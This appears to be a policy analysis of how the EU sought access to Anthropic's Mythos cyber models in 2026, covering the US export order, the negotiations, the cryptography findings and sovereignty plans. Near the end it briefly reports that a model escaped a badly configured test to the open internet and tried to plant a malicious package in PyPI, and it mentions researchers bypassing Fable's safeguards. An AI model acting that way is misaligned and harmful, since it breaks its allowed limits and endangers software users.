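On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in software before hackers found them. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that most of the partners were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first testers outside the US, Techzine reported, but no EU body had access.

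The Commission got information about the model but not access to it. On 17 April its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice, which obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports. The Commission and Anthropic had met four or five times by 11 May, and later that month Regnier said that Anthropic had supplied "extensive information" on the risks. But officials couldn't check the company's account against the model, or use the model to search the EU's networks for weaknesses.

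European banks also lacked access to Mythos. The largest US banks could already test their systems with it, and European finance ministers demanded the same access for their own banks.

OpenAI was more forthcoming. In May it offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office, European governments and businesses, along with briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, said that AI laboratories "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was also good marketing, since European officials were complaining about a competitor at the time.

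The week before, Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and ENISA because, IAPP reported, the invitation had come at short notice. It later gave the same reason for missing the Senate hearing in Canberra. Thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that month, asking for ENISA to be given access to Mythos.

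Each additional user adds another way for a dangerous model to leak, which was one reason to keep the group small. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers. He called the EU AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which had a record of testing models.

European officials were negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, but the company might not have been free to grant it. White House officials, citing security, had rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that EU access would probably need US approval too, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*.

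Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing. Anthropic also extended the programme to 150 more companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. ENISA still had no access. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," its spokesperson said, according to The Next Web.

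### The order of 12 June and its legal basis

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order that led it to suspend both models for all customers. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and had been available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

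The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a Commerce Department licence before any foreign national could have access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

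Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It lets the department tell one company, privately and without first publishing a rule, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

- A regulation on exports for military intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.
- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

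Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that, according to Lutnick, officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this fear doesn't obviously justify barring the citizens of every country. The government could reply that a hostile agency can use an account in Paris as easily as one in Moscow, but the same reasoning would let it restrict almost any online service that a hostile agency would find useful.

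The harder question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user only sends requests and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

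The department could argue that foreign developers can copy many of a model's skills by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In response, the Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to the code its programmers wrote, yet the rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

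Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. On 18 June they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the legal process for identifying an emerging technology, which includes public notice, whether other models had the same capability, and whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A technology company sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful, and the government could impose such a requirement again.

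### Brussels objects, and the G7 has lunch

On 14 June the Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day, Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

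The order discriminated against foreigners on paper, since it put a French hospital under the same restriction as a Russian intelligence officer but did not restrict Americans. In practice, Americans also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. The effects became unequal on 26 June, when the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.

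Some organisations had never lost access to Mythos Preview, the April version. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had it (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Constantin describes ENISA as cut off, but it had lost only an offer of access. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

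The suspension came just before a G7 summit in France. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due to join the leaders on 17 June for a working lunch on the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The guest list also included the heads of smaller developers, among them France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs and Canada's Cohere.

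On his way to the summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". At the lunch, he and the Europeans had a chance to raise this with Amodei and Trump's government together, which the Commission had not managed to do in its own talks. The order stayed in force for another 13 days.

### How access returned

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter the company developed with officials during the suspension blocks the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, barring Europeans from Fable did little to keep the ability described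 in the Amazon report away from China.

The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained that the government had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests. European customers had learned that a foreign government might withdraw the model or have it modified.

Mythos 5 took much longer to reach Europe. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners. ENISA got the model in September, about three months after the first partners. Regnier said on 10 September that ENISA had access and was testing it "following our constructive engagement with Anthropic" (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

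Anthropic had already launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, for verified organisations on 1 September, but ENISA was not among them. Britain's AI Security Institute had a long record of working with Anthropic as a tester, but it was not included either, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

Around the time ENISA got access to Mythos 5, Anthropic published an evaluation that gave European officials another reason to want access. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a badly configured test had let the model reach the open internet, where it tried to place a malicious package in PyPI, a public software repository.

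### Who caused the delay?

The Commission confirmed that ENISA had access 156 days after the announcement of Project Glasswing. Different obstacles delayed access at different times.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | Anthropic had not invited any EU body; the White House opposed wider distribution |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | Anthropic and the EU had not agreed the conditions |
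| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | The US order required a licence for foreign nationals |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Anthropic was coordinating foreign access with the US government and negotiating with the EU over how ENISA could use the model |

The export order accounts for only 18 days, but American influence lasted longer. White House objections may have discouraged Anthropic from inviting the EU in the spring, and the company still needed to work with officials on foreign access after the order ended. But Anthropic had some freedom. It had given the model to Britain's institute, and it made ENISA an offer only weeks after those objections became known.

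The clearest sign of delay on the European side is from early June, when a source told Agence Europe that there had to be "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access to the model". This was reasonable for a tool that finds ways into computer networks, but ENISA could perhaps have prepared for it in April. Neither side has published the terms, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic or the EU was asking for more.

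ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This suggests that EU procedure need not take months, although the EU had been dealing with OpenAI over access since May and had probably settled most of the terms.

The last and longest period is the hardest to explain. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was available only to approved US organisations after 30 June, which suggests Washington was responsible. But Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) describes months of intense negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model, which suggests Anthropic and the EU were responsible. Both the US restriction and the negotiations could have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show how much of the 72 days each accounts for.

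The AI Act may have helped end the wait. Regnier had said in May that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began, the Commission would make sure it got Mythos "if needed". ENISA got access 39 days after those powers began. The Commission hasn't said whether its threat made a difference, and there is no sign that it formally demanded the model.

BDM presents ENISA's testing as an exercise of Article 55 of the Act, but ENISA negotiated its access rather than relying on the Commission's power to demand it.

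A formal demand would have been of little use in June even if the AI Office had already had its powers. Anthropic would have risked prosecution in the US if it had complied without a US licence, and a fine in Europe if it had refused. Only the US government could have resolved this conflict, by granting a licence or lifting the order.

### Who heard first about the cryptography findings

Europe also depends on American companies and officials to learn what the models discover. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public, and they didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods.

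The US government briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat to the public.

It is unclear when EU bodies learned of the weaknesses, but they knew by 5 December, the date of the public announcement. An attentive official might have suspected a problem on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography. The AI Act probably didn't entitle the EU to earlier notice, because its reporting duty covers serious incidents, not mathematical discoveries.

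Telling few people made sense because anyone who learned the details could attack systems that still used the weak algorithms. But European banks and governments depend on widely used cryptography as much as American ones do. The National Security Agency also gathers foreign intelligence, so other governments may worry that it could exploit a weakness they don't know about.

The EU can protect itself without knowing the method. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. An EU roadmap from June 2025 gives member states until the end of 2030 to move their critical infrastructure to post-quantum cryptography. Officials now have to decide whether that is soon enough. They would also need to know which algorithms are affected before they could choose what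 to replace first.

### Sovereignty plans old and new

After the June suspension, Virkkunen said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology to be adopted swiftly. The Commission had already presented its technology sovereignty package at the start of June, more than a week before Lutnick's letter, and had announced plans for a law on cloud and AI computing capacity in April 2025. Canada also presented its plan for an alternative to the large AI companies before the suspension.

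The suspension gave supporters of these plans a better argument. Until June, European politicians' warnings that Washington might cut off access to AI were hypothetical. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said afterwards that the episode showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". That argument could still help a law pass Parliament, even if the Commission drafted the law before the suspension.

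Two other projects are more closely connected to the dispute. By early June the French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral had begun developing a European alternative to Mythos, and The Next Web reports that the lack of access prompted them. On 7 July the Commission presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, which Euronews covered under the headline *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). According to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the plan aims to strengthen the EU's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways to get secure access to them. The Commission would have needed some plan for AI hacking tools anyway, but the part on access addresses the problem that arose in the spring.

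The think tank CEPS (2026) had argued in June that the AI Office should be able to test models' offensive cyber skills itself instead of relying on what developers declare. CEPS wrote that the EU was not shaping the AI ecosystem "but queuing for it", because ENISA had spent weeks asking a private company for a place in Glasswing.

### Trade pressure

The US had also been pressing the EU over its digital rules since well before the access dispute. In November 2025 Lutnick said in Brussels that the EU would have to loosen those rules to get lower US tariffs on steel and aluminium. The following month the US Trade Representative's office named Mistral among several European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept treating American technology firms in ways the office considered unfair.

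Lutnick was therefore in charge of both the export order and some of the trade pressure. There is no public evidence that the two were connected, though it would be natural for European officials to suspect it. The order applied to every foreign country, including those with no digital rules that Washington disliked, and he lifted it after Anthropic changed its safeguards, without any announced concession from the EU. But the episode showed that access to AI models could be used in a trade dispute, even if nobody used it that way in June.

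### Cooperation between testers

The EU and the US had already agreed to cooperate on testing. In April 2024 the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, announced plans for a regular dialogue. That November, both sides joined an international network of similar bodies. Neither arrangement gave the EU a right to use an American company's model.

Britain has been closer than the EU to the US testers. Its institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and in December the US government told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the cryptography findings. Those relations are older than the 2026 disputes, which made the EU's existing disadvantage more visible.

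The June order seems to have widened the gap. While trying to get its models back on the market, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments continued existing work. Anthropic made no similar promises to the EU in its announcement. It named Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all American companies, as its partners in drafting a common scale for such weaknesses.

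The Commission and its research service, the Joint Research Centre, are building a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026. The platform would address one likely objection from developers, that the EU has nowhere safe to run a dangerous model, but the EU would still need to obtain a model to test.
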